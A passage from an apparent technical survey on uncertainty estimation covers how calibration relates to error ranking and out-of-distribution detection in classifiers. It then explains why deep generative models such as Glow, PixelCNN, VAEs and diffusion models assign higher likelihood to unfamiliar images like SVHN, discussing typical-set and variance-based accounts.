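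Model B's fault is much easier to repair. Replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 would bring its ECE to zero and keep its perfect ranking, but no such replacement can fix model A's ranking, because its confidence never varies. Poor ranking is therefore the more serious fault in a system that can abstain, as long as there are labeled data for correcting the calibration. Galil and colleagues point out that calibration matters more than ranking when a system has to answer every time, as a weather forecaster does. The stated probabilities then have to be right, and a ranking is of little use.

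### Confidence outside the training distribution

Suppose two classifiers give identical outputs on every familiar input. They then have the same ECE on familiar test data, and the same value of any other measure computed from those data, however large the test set is. On unfamiliar inputs, the first classifier always spreads its probability evenly over the K classes, so its confidence is 1/K, while the second always has a confidence of 1. If confidence is the detection score and no familiar input gets a confidence of exactly 1/K or 1, the first classifier has an AUROC of 1 for OOD detection and the second has an AUROC of 0.

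Real networks are less arbitrary than the one in the thought experiment. They use the same weights to process familiar and unfamiliar images, so a training method that changes confidence on one usually changes it on the other. The thought experiment shows that better calibration does not guarantee better detection, but it does not show how strongly the two are linked in practice.

A similar problem arises in a more realistic example, where a single measurement x distinguishes cats from dogs. Both animals are equally common, and their measurements follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on −2 for cats and 2 for dogs. The true probability of "dog" is σ(4x), where σ is the function from Platt scaling. A classifier that returns this probability is perfectly calibrated, and no classifier can be more accurate. But at x = 8, far from the measurements of nearly all cats and dogs,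 it gives "dog" a probability of practically 1.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, explain the conflict by comparing the best possible rules for the two kinds of detection. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the best rule for avoiding errors on familiar inputs accepts an input when its most likely class has a true probability of at least 1 − c. The best rule for OOD detection accepts it when

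p(x|in) / p(x|out) > (1 − π)/π

Here p(x|in) and p(x|out) are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and π is the share of inputs that are familiar. Suppose that rejections cost a tenth as much as errors, that half of all inputs are unfamiliar, and that the unfamiliar ones are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The two rules then give these decisions:

| x | Confidence | p(x\|in) | p(x\|in) / p(x\|out) | Best rule for avoiding errors | Best rule for OOD detection |
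|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.054 | 1.1 | Reject | Accept |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | 4.0 | Accept | Accept |
| 8 | Above 0.9999 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | Accept | Reject |

The two rules disagree both between the classes and far outside them. If the classes were farther apart, few familiar inputs would fall near 0, between them, and both rules would reject an input there. Zhu and colleagues use this agreement to explain why plain confidence is a strong baseline for both tasks. Plain confidence catches unfamiliar inputs that fall between the classes but misses those that lie beyond them.

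Calibration would limit confidence on unfamiliar inputs if it held on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The classifier is always wrong on inputs from new classes, so their share of the inputs with confidence c cannot exceed the error rate, which is 1 − c if the classifier is calibrated. At a confidence of 0.95, that share is at most 5%. Achieving this calibration requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be and how common they are. It also doesn't ensure detection. A classifier that always reported its overall accuracy on the mixture as its confidence would be calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

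### Doubt about the label

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many of its photographs are ordinary images that contain objects from several classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find images with more than one valid label, and several scores showed much higher uncertainty on them than on other ImageNet images. A good classifier should be uncertain about these images, since no single answer is correct.

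Uncertainty about ambiguous images causes trouble when it also serves as a detection score. Li and colleagues compared ambiguous images with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes that do not overlap with ImageNet's 1,000. The scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This comparison is harder than usual because it leaves out the familiar images with one clear label. But the ambiguous images are part of the familiar data, and a detector that rejects uncertain inputs will reject many of them.

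The opposite mistake happens when the network is confident about an unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues found that the logit scores they tested did about as well as guessing on a class of striped textures. They also trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and gave it photographs of dogs. It confidently classified many of the dogs as trucks, with almost the same range of confidence as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

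These failures extend beyond a few unusual classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. With confidence as the score, FPR95 averaged 66.5%, so the detectors accepted about two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. The averages for the maximum logit, energy and entropy were also above 60%.

A test with text produced even worse results but is less convincing. The language model BART, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. On sentence pairs drawn from image captions, FPR95 was about 95% for every score, which is what a random score would give. But these pairs have the same three possible labels as the training data, so the model can still classify them correctly, and accepting them is a failure only if the goal is to detect a change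 of source.

Defenders of logit scores can reply that label doubt, though different from unfamiliarity, is useful as long as it is more common among unfamiliar inputs. It often is, especially when those inputs are very different from the training classes. Broad pretraining also helps. The table gives FPR95 for two of the 14 classifiers, the second of which is a very large vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2, a method that learns from images without labels.

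| Network | Score | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Confidence | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Maximum logit | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | Confidence | 56.2% | 48.0% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | Maximum logit | 44.8% | 34.4% |

The improvement is large, though even the best combination still accepts a third of the textures. Li and colleagues also compared 54 classifiers and found that AUROC generally rose with ImageNet accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the strongest detectors were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Those networks had already been trained on the supposedly new classes, so their results are weak evidence about detecting classes that are new to the whole network.

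Li and colleagues are right that logit scores do not measure unfamiliarity, and better calibration does not change that. Their results do not show that the scores are useless, but a score's usefulness depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive, and this cannot be determined from the in-distribution data.

### Calibration and ranking in large comparisons

Galil and colleagues measured calibration and ranking on 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, using confidence to separate correct from wrong predictions. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, and its rank correlation with ECE was −0.44. Since a lower ECE means better calibration, better-calibrated classifiers tended to rank their predictions better.

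The tendency varied between families of networks. Among 33 ResNets the correlation was −0.74, stronger than in the whole collection. Among 28 XCiT transformers it was 0.76, so better-calibrated networks tended to be worse at ranking. The effect of network size varied just as much. In the table, a positive correlation means that larger networks did better.

| Family | Networks | Size and ranking | Size and calibration |
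|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet | 13 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.79 | 0.94 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.77 | −0.90 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.63 | −0.47 |

Larger NFNets were better at both calibration and detection, and larger EfficientNetV2s were worse at both. In the other two families, larger networks were better at one and worse at the other. Several of these families are small, so the exact values are uncertain. But the overall figure of −0.44 clearly depends on which networks people happened to publish, and it is a poor guide to how improving a particular network's calibration will affect its detection.

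A correlation can also arise because something else improves both qualities. One candidate is knowledge distillation, which trains a network to match the outputs of another network, its teacher. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed in only one aspect of their training, and distillation improved ECE and AUROC more than any other training method they examined. Distillation often improved both measures even when the teacher was much worse on them. The study did not establish why distillation helps.

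Tao and colleagues found that the correlation between ECE and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was generally low across 80 language models. It was closest to zero for hedging, the measure that did best on average. Choosing a model for its low ECE would therefore give almost no indication of how well its hedging separates right answers from wrong ones.

All these figures concern errors on familiar questions or images. In a companion study, also published in 2023, Galil and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on images from new classes. Distillation improved detection there too. The vision transformers that had done best on familiar images were also the best detectors. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, did well at detection, and one version had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than that of 96% of the other classifiers. Someone choosing among finished networks may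 therefore find one that is both well calibrated and good at detection.

Dropout worked well for detecting new classes, but on familiar images it lowered the AUROC for finding errors in all 11 networks that Galil and colleagues tested, by between 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points. They used entropy as the score with dropout and confidence without it, so the change of score may explain part of the decline.

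### Methods that make errors harder to find

To show what a calibration method does to a given network, researchers have to train that network with and without the method, rather than compare finished networks. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, did this with several popular methods and found that most made errors harder to detect. Mixup reduced the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 4.14% to 2.97%, but the AUROC for finding errors fell from 90.8% to 86.9%. The later paper by Zhu and colleagues also tested methods designed for OOD detection. The table gives that paper's AUROC for finding errors with a network of the same design.

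| Method | Purpose | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | Baseline | 90.1% | 84.9% |
| Focal loss | Calibration | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| Mixup | Calibration | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Label smoothing | Calibration | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Outlier exposure | OOD detection | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| LogitNorm | OOD detection | 88.8% | 79.6% |
| Maximum logit | OOD detection | 85.0% | 77.7% |
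| Energy | OOD detection | 84.7% | 76.8% |
| ODIN | OOD detection | 79.5% | 69.0% |

Focal loss provides the clearest evidence that calibration and ranking can change independently. It cut the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 14.98% to 5.66% but left the AUROC almost unchanged. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC substantially, especially on CIFAR-10.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm from label smoothing and similar methods to the way they lower confidence on all predictions, including correct ones. For example, if nine correct predictions have a confidence of 0.99 and one wrong prediction has 0.95, the ranking is perfect, but average confidence exceeds accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. Setting all ten confidences to 0.9 would make the calibration perfect but eliminate the ranking. Real methods are less extreme, but in the experiments label smoothing increased the overlap between the confidences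 of correct and wrong predictions.

The harm depends on the measure. Mixup lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10, but it also reduced the share of wrong predictions accepted, from 43.3% to 40.7%, at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct ones. A user working at that threshold would have been slightly better off with mixup.

The poor results for the maximum logit, energy and ODIN are easier to avoid, because these methods do not change the trained network. A system can use energy to look for unfamiliar inputs and confidence to look for errors. Label smoothing and LogitNorm change the network's weights, so if they erase a useful difference between two inputs, adjusting the logits afterward may not restore it.

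### Conflicting results on temperature scaling

Galil and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling greatly improves the ranking of correct and wrong predictions, but Zhu and colleagues found that it hardly helps. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the temperature on held-out data, AUROC fell by between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points in all six combinations of network and dataset. Even when they chose it on the test set itself, the largest gain was about 0.2 points.

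The direction of the correction probably explains most of the disagreement. In the larger study, the networks whose ranking improved tended to have a fitted T below 1, and a T above 1 tended to make the ranking worse. Zhu and colleagues used conventionally trained CIFAR networks, which are typically overconfident and so need a T above 1. Many public ImageNet classifiers were trained with label smoothing or mixup, which can leave a network underconfident.

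A low temperature may help to find errors because it makes confidence depend mostly on the gap between the two highest logits, and when a classifier is wrong, the right answer is often its second choice. ODIN, which uses a very high temperature to find unfamiliar inputs, had the worst results in the table above for finding errors. Calibration, finding errors and finding unfamiliar inputs may therefore each need a different temperature.

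Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, discuss this conflict and conclude that temperature scaling can improve the ranking, but only modestly. They measure ranking by the selective classification gap, which compares a classifier that may abstain with an ideal one that accepts all its correct predictions before any wrong one. If the accuracy without abstaining is a, the ideal accuracy at coverage c, the share of inputs accepted, is

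1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

With ideal confidence scores, a classifier that is 80% accurate could answer 80% of its inputs without a mistake, or 90% of them with 88.9% accuracy. If it answers 80% of its inputs and gets only 92% of those answers right, its accuracy at that coverage is eight percentage points below the ideal.

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on this gap that sums separate contributions, including ambiguous labels, a model too simple for the task and errors in the ranking. A strictly increasing correction to the confidence preserves the ranking, so it leaves the gap unchanged. Histogram binning can widen the gap because it gives every prediction in a bin the same confidence.

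The experiments used three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but left the average gap across all levels of coverage largely unchanged. An ensemble of five networks reduced the gap most. Disagreement among its members can reorder predictions in ways that correcting one network's confidence cannot.

The findings are consistent with each other if temperature scaling can slightly improve or slightly worsen ranking. It is not a general method for finding errors, but it may be worth trying on an underconfident network and comparing the AUROC before and after.

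### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration, a stricter kind of calibration, does improve ranking. It requires confidence to match accuracy within many groups of inputs as well as overall. In the earlier example of day and night photographs, a confidence of 0.8 matched accuracy overall but not within either group. The classifier is calibrated in both groups only if its confidence averages 0.9 by day and 0.7 at night. If it assigns 0.9 to every day photograph and 0.7 to every night photograph, its AUROC for finding errors rises from 0.5 to 0.66.

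With more and finer groups, confidence has to match the true chance of being correct more closely. Rabanser and Papernot describe a 2025 result that links this to a practical test, which is to train a second model to predict whether the classifier will be wrong on each input. If the second model does no better than the classifier's own confidence, the classifier is close to multicalibrated and little ranking error remains. If it does better, the confidence is missing information that could help find errors. In the experiments on CIFAR-100, only the ensembles and the networks trained with a method that relabels uncertain examples could reliably predict their own errors, while the networks with temperature scaling could not.

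Multicalibration still depends on labeled examples from each group. The cat-dog classifier's developers can treat photographs taken at night as a group because the held-out data include some. If they never collected photographs of airplanes, even a classifier calibrated within every group they checked could give an airplane a confidence of 0.99.

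## Deep generative models that give higher density to unfamiliar images

In 2018, three groups of researchers found that density models can fail badly at detecting unfamiliar images. Generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher density to photographs of house numbers than to their training images. A detector that rejects low-density inputs would therefore accept the house numbers and reject the animals and vehicles. Many newer generative models, including diffusion models, behave the same way.

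### Flows, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length, the latent code. Training pushes the codes toward a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian, whose density is easy to compute. The density of the image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

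The first term is the log-density of the code. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The matrix ∂f/∂x contains the partial derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales small volumes near x.

If the input is a single number x and z = f(x) = 10x, an interval of width 0.01 around x becomes an interval of width 0.1 around z. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density at x is ten times the density at z. At x = 0, the Gaussian density of z is 0.40 and the density of x is 4.0. At x = 0.2, the density of z is 0.054 and the density of x is 0.54.

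For an arbitrary network with thousands of inputs, the determinant would take far too long to compute. Flows therefore use special layers. A coupling layer splits its input into halves a and b, passes b on unchanged, and replaces a with

a′ = exp(s(b)) · a + t(b)

where s and t are ordinary neural networks. Since b is still available afterward, one can recompute s(b) and t(b) and recover a exactly. The layer's volume term is just the sum of the outputs of s. Glow, the best-known flow of the time, stacks many coupling layers and mixes the color channels between them with small matrices called 1×1 convolutions.

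PixelCNN is an autoregressive model, which means that it predicts an image one value at a time. The probability of the whole image is the product

p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A convolutional network outputs a probability for every possible pixel value at each position, given the values at earlier positions. It can compute the probability of an existing image in one pass, but generating a new image is slow because the network has to produce the values one at a time.

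A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each image comes from a short code z drawn from a simple distribution p(z). A decoder network turns the code into a distribution over images. The exact density would require averaging over every possible code, so a second network, the encoder, proposes likely codes q(z|x) for a given image, and training maximizes a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

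The first term is higher when the decoder can reproduce the image from its code. The second penalizes codes that are unlikely under p(z).

Researchers usually report the results of all three kinds of model in bits per dimension (BPD):

BPD = −log₂ p(x) / D

Here D is the number of values in the image, so a 32 × 32 color photograph has D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Lower BPD means higher density.

### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiment

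Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing). They tested the first on SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and the second on MNIST (handwritten digits). They also tried constant images, mid-gray for the first model and black for the second, and random noise. The table gives average BPD.

| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
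|---|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same set | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar images (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Constant image | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap between CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN is 1.075 bits per value. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that comes to about 3,300 bits (2,290 nats), or a density ratio of roughly 10⁹⁹⁴. For FashionMNIST and MNIST, which have 784 values per image, the gap is 1.125 bits per value, or about 610 nats per image.

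Histograms of the log-likelihoods show the whole SVHN and MNIST sets shifted toward higher values, so a few odd images did not cause these averages. Although the model was small enough to fit on one graphics processor, its 3.46 BPD on CIFAR-10 was close to the 3.35 of the full-size Glow, so it was not a poor model by the usual standard. On SVHN test images, the CIFAR-10 model came within a third of a bit per dimension of a Glow trained on SVHN itself, which reached 2.057 BPD.

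The densities contain some information about familiarity. Random noise gets a far lower density than anything else in the table. Its BPD under the CIFAR-10 model is well above 8, the value every image would get from a model that assigned equal probability to all 256 pixel levels. But the constant images, which look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10, get the highest density.

Other pairs of datasets gave the same result. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrities' faces, gave SVHN images higher density than CelebA images. One trained on ImageNet gave higher density to SVHN by a wide margin and to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by a modest one. The effect runs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower density than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST lower density than MNIST.

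PixelCNN and the VAE also failed on both main pairs. The three models compute likelihoods in very different ways, so a flaw peculiar to flows could not have produced all the results. Nalisnick and colleagues left out generative adversarial networks, for which evaluating a likelihood is an open problem.

Two familiar remedies for overconfident classifiers did not help. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different starting weights left the gap almost unchanged. Early stopping would not have worked either, because SVHN had the lower BPD throughout training.

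Two other groups found this at about the same time. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang saw it with Glow on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The later version of their paper, *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018), also reports that models of FashionMNIST give higher likelihood to MNIST than to FashionMNIST. Hendrycks and colleagues came across the effect while testing outlier exposure on PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. With BPD as the score, a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of only 15.8%, so the SVHN image had the higher likelihood in about five of six random pairs of one image from each dataset.

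The failure was uneven across the rest of their results. AUROC was 52% for CIFAR-100, 69% for textures, 75% for photographs of scenes and 100% for Gaussian noise. Language models trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, did better. They detected other kinds of text with an average AUROC of 78% when predicting characters and 81% when predicting words.

### Looking for the cause in the volume term

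A flow's log-density is the sum of a latent density term and a volume term, so Nalisnick and colleagues checked which one favored the house numbers in SVHN. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, roughly as it should be, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it.

There was also a theoretical reason to suspect the volume term. Maximizing it rewards a network for reacting strongly to small changes in the input, which regularization methods have long penalized. The term can also grow with the number of input values. The published code for Glow limits this growth with scale factors that cannot exceed 1, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that this version still gave higher density to unfamiliar images.

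To test the suspicion, they built a Glow whose coupling layers only shift values and never rescale them:

a′ = a + t(b)

The 1×1 convolutions still change volumes, but by an amount that depends only on their weights, so the volume term is the same for every image and cannot contribute to a difference in density between datasets. This constant-volume Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, still assigned higher density to SVHN images than to its training images.

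The volume term therefore isn't necessary for the failure, even though it explains the failure of the ordinary Glow. In the constant-volume model, the whole difference in density must come from the latent density. With a Gaussian latent distribution, this means the SVHN codes lie closer to the origin on average. Choi and colleagues overgeneralize when they draw this conclusion for all flows with a Gaussian latent distribution. In the ordinary Glow of Nalisnick and colleagues, the SVHN codes had slightly lower latent density, so they lay slightly farther from the origin.

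### How smaller variance raises the average density

The constant-volume model is simple enough for an approximate analysis. Let p* be the training distribution, q the unfamiliar one and p the model's density. Near a point x₀, a second-order expansion gives

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

where g is the gradient of log p at x₀, and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Now average this expression over q, average it over p*, and subtract the second result from the first. The constant log p(x₀) cancels. If both distributions have the mean x₀, the gradient term averages to zero in each. This leaves

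E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two distributions, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When the difference is positive, the unfamiliar data have the higher average log-density.

The formula is exact for a model that is itself a Gaussian. Suppose the training data have one value per example, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Its log-density is −x²/2 plus a constant, so H = −1. Unfamiliar data with mean 0 and variance 0.25 then have an average log-density ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1) = 0.375 nats higher, because they lie closer to the peak on average. With 3,072 independent values of this kind per example, the difference would be 1,152 nats, even though the model has made no error.

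For the constant-volume Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derive a Hessian whose diagonal entries are −α_c²/σ² for every pixel in color channel c. Here σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian, and α_c depends only on the weights of the 1×1 convolutions. They then insert the measured variances of the two datasets, summed over the 1,024 positions in each channel with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

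E_SVHN[log p(x)] − E_CIFAR-10[log p(x)]
≈ −(1/2σ²) · [α₁²(49.6 − 61.9) + α₂²(52.7 − 59.2) + α₃²(53.6 − 68.1)]
= (1/2σ²) · [12.3α₁² + 6.5α₂² + 14.5α₃²]

The result is positive for any weights unless all three α are zero, because squares can't be negative. If the approximation is right, longer training or an ensemble could not remove the gap, and neither removed it in the experiments. Replacing the Gaussian with another latent density whose logarithm curves downward everywhere, such as a logistic one, would not change the sign.

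The formula also explains the asymmetry. If SVHN is the training set and CIFAR-10 the unfamiliar one, the variances swap and the predicted difference becomes negative. The variances also match the ImageNet results. ImageNet, the two CIFAR sets and SVHN have similar means, but ImageNet has the largest variance and SVHN clearly the smallest, and the ImageNet model gave SVHN by far the highest density. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance.

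This can be tested directly by reducing the variance of a set of images and checking whether their density rises. Moving every pixel halfway toward mid-gray, for example, cuts the variance to a quarter. When Nalisnick and colleagues grayed images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN in this way, the likelihood of both sets increased. Graying an image completely produces the constant mid-gray image, which has a BPD of 0.589.

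Graying images gives better evidence than comparing datasets because the pictures still show the same objects. But it doesn't prove that variance determines the density. Moving every pixel toward gray also shrinks the differences between neighboring pixels, so a model that gave smooth images higher density for some other reason would respond the same way.

### What the variance analysis does not cover

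Nalisnick and colleagues call their expansion a crude approximation, and it depends on several assumptions:

- Equal means. The average SVHN image differs from the average CIFAR-10 image by less than 38 of 256 brightness levels at every position, which they consider close enough. But the variances above imply a standard deviation of about 60 levels for a typical pixel, so 38 levels is not a small difference, and the gradient term may not vanish.
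- A local expansion. The formula is accurate only near x₀, which here is the average image, a blur that resembles no actual photograph. Real images lie far from it.
- Uncorrelated pixels. The derivation keeps the variance of each pixel and drops the covariances between pixels, although neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated.
- Constant volume. The ordinary Glow, which produced the 2.389 BPD, is outside the analysis, as are PixelCNN and the VAE. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that their result doesn't apply to the flows of Choi and Jang either, since those rescale values too.

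The derivation also simplifies by treating the shifts t(b) as if they did not depend on the image, although neural networks compute them from half of the image's values. Without that dependence, the flow would be a linear map and its density an ordinary Gaussian.

The derivation therefore doesn't fully support the claim that the problem would persist in any constant-volume Glow, whatever its weights. The formula predicts the sign of the gap for a Gaussian model of the pixels, and experiments show the same sign even for models that are far from Gaussian. But the formula doesn't explain why the overall variance should affect a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from its neighbors. Nalisnick and colleagues wrote that they could not conclude that the behavior was a pathology of deep generative models, and that it might instead be a basic limitation of likelihoods in high dimensions.

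### Diffusion models and other newer generators

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds a random amount of Gaussian noise to each image, and a network learns to predict that noise. The sum of the prediction errors over all noise levels, with suitable weights, gives a bound on the negative log-likelihood, so a diffusion model can score an image much as a VAE does.

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, did this with a model trained on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN was 0.091, even worse than PixelCNN++'s. This is close to the result for flows, for which *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below 0.10 on the same pair.

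*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) breaks the error down by noise level. A model trained on CIFAR-10 had a lower average error on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 at every level. A model trained on FashionMNIST had a lower error on MNIST at low noise levels, but a lower error on FashionMNIST at higher ones. Goodier and Campbell's explanation is that faint noise is easier to spot on a plain image, whatever the image shows. They also report an AUROC of 0.941 for the full bound on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which is hard to reconcile with their error curves or with the result of Heng and colleagues.

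The most complete recent replication is *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026). It uses flow matching, a current method for training continuous flows. In a continuous flow, a network moves each image gradually to its latent code instead of passing it through a fixed stack of layers, and the likelihood is still exact. The table shows the AUROC for every combination of three datasets, with log-likelihood as the score.

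| Trained on | Tested against CIFAR-10 | Tested against SVHN | Tested against CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | – | 0.999 |
| CelebA | 0.728 | 0.179 | – |

Eight years after the first reports, deep generative models still give higher density to some unfamiliar images. Reversing the score would not help someone who doesn't know in advance which unfamiliar images to expect. It would raise a result of 0.105 to 0.895, but it would also lower one of 0.980 to 0.020, and it would make no difference for the pair of CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

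Bomatter and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 model on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. Noise was easy to detect, with an AUROC of 1.00 for Gaussian noise. Reduced contrast gave 0.19, so the faded photographs usually had higher likelihood than untouched ones, as in the graying experiment. Gaussian blur gave 0.20. Blur mainly removes differences between neighboring pixels, which the variance analysis ignores, so the variance of single pixels is unlikely to fully explain the higher likelihoods. In their CIFAR-10 and SVHN test, simple images with constant backgrounds had the highest likelihoods, and some of these were CIFAR-10 photographs.

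Models of larger images also favor plain ones. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the images to which diffusion models give the highest likelihood. The search found blurry pictures with little detail and, under other settings, unnatural cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. According to *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (2022), DenseFlow, a newer flow, also gave very high likelihood to sketches, to artistic renditions and to photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of images close to ImageNet but outside it.

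These models almost never generate the unfamiliar images to which they assign high density. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) confirmed the effect for flows and diffusion models on many pairs of datasets. They found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST assigned notably lower likelihood to its own samples than to MNIST digits. A model's own samples are in-distribution for it by definition, so low density would not have indicated unfamiliarity here even if the model had matched its training data perfectly. Proposed explanations include the typical set, which Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) put forward in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, and the lower entropy of simple data, the subject of *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021).

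Improving a density model does not reliably make it a better detector. Li and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on CelebA and used their likelihoods to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows that gave held-out faces the lowest likelihood detected poorly, but AUROC also fell once that likelihood improved past a certain point. The researchers also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a large model trained on ImageNet that works on a compressed version of each image. With its training loss as the score, it failed badly on photographs of textures but did fairly well on the plants and animals of iNaturalist. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy versions, though it had never trained on them.

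Results are more encouraging when the density model is trained on image features instead of pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) passes each image through a pretrained encoder whose features group images by content, then trains a diffusion model on those features. The diffusion model assigned high likelihood to familiar images and low likelihood to unfamiliar ones. The failures on raw pixels therefore don't rule out density models in general, though this kind of detector depends on an encoder that separates familiar from unfamiliar content.

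## Explanations of the high densities

Researchers disagree about whether the high density of some unfamiliar images is a fault of the models. Some argue that even a perfect model of the training distribution could give such images higher density than its own training data, because high density does not mean high probability. Others argue that a perfect model would give them almost no density, and that real models give them more because of what networks learn from images. For pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the evidence favors the second view. The difference between density and probability still explains how a model trained on CIFAR-10 can mistakenly give SVHN's house numbers high density but almost never generate one.

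### Typical sets

The probability of a small region is roughly its density times its volume, so a region of very high density can hold almost no probability. Take a standard Gaussian with 3,072 independent values, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. Its log-density is

log p(x) = −(3,072/2) · log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

The squared norm ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 squared values, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so for nearly every sample it is close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of √6,144 ≈ 78. At the origin it is 0, so the log-density there is about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, even though samples almost never fall near the origin.

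Samples rarely fall near the origin, despite the higher density there, because the region has so little volume. A typical sample lies about 55 units from the origin. A ball of half that radius has about 10⁹²⁵ times less volume than the full ball, while the density at the origin is only about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at the typical distance. The higher density does not offset the smaller volume, so the probability of a sample landing in the inner ball is below 10⁻²⁵⁷.

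The region where samples do fall is the typical set. For single inputs, it contains every x that satisfies

|−log p(x) − H(p)| ≤ ε

where the entropy H(p) is the average of −log p(x) over samples, and ε is a small tolerance. For the standard Gaussian, this is a thin shell around the origin. In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Gaussian centered on a uniformly gray image. The gray image has the highest density, but no sample looks anything like it. They conjecture that deep generative models behave in the same way, since a model of FashionMNIST gives its highest density to an all-black image and never generates one. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also start from the mismatch between the typical set and the region of high density. On this account, a detector should reject densities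 that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) criticise the typicality explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argue that if typicality explains the result for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, house numbers must be possible but very rare draws from the distribution behind CIFAR-10. The two distributions then overlap, so no detector can separate them perfectly. This is true, but the unavoidable error may be negligible. For example, zero-mean Gaussians with variances of 1 and 0.25 overlap everywhere, but in 3,072 dimensions their samples have squared norms of about 3,072 and 768, so a cut-off between the two would almost never misclassify a sample.

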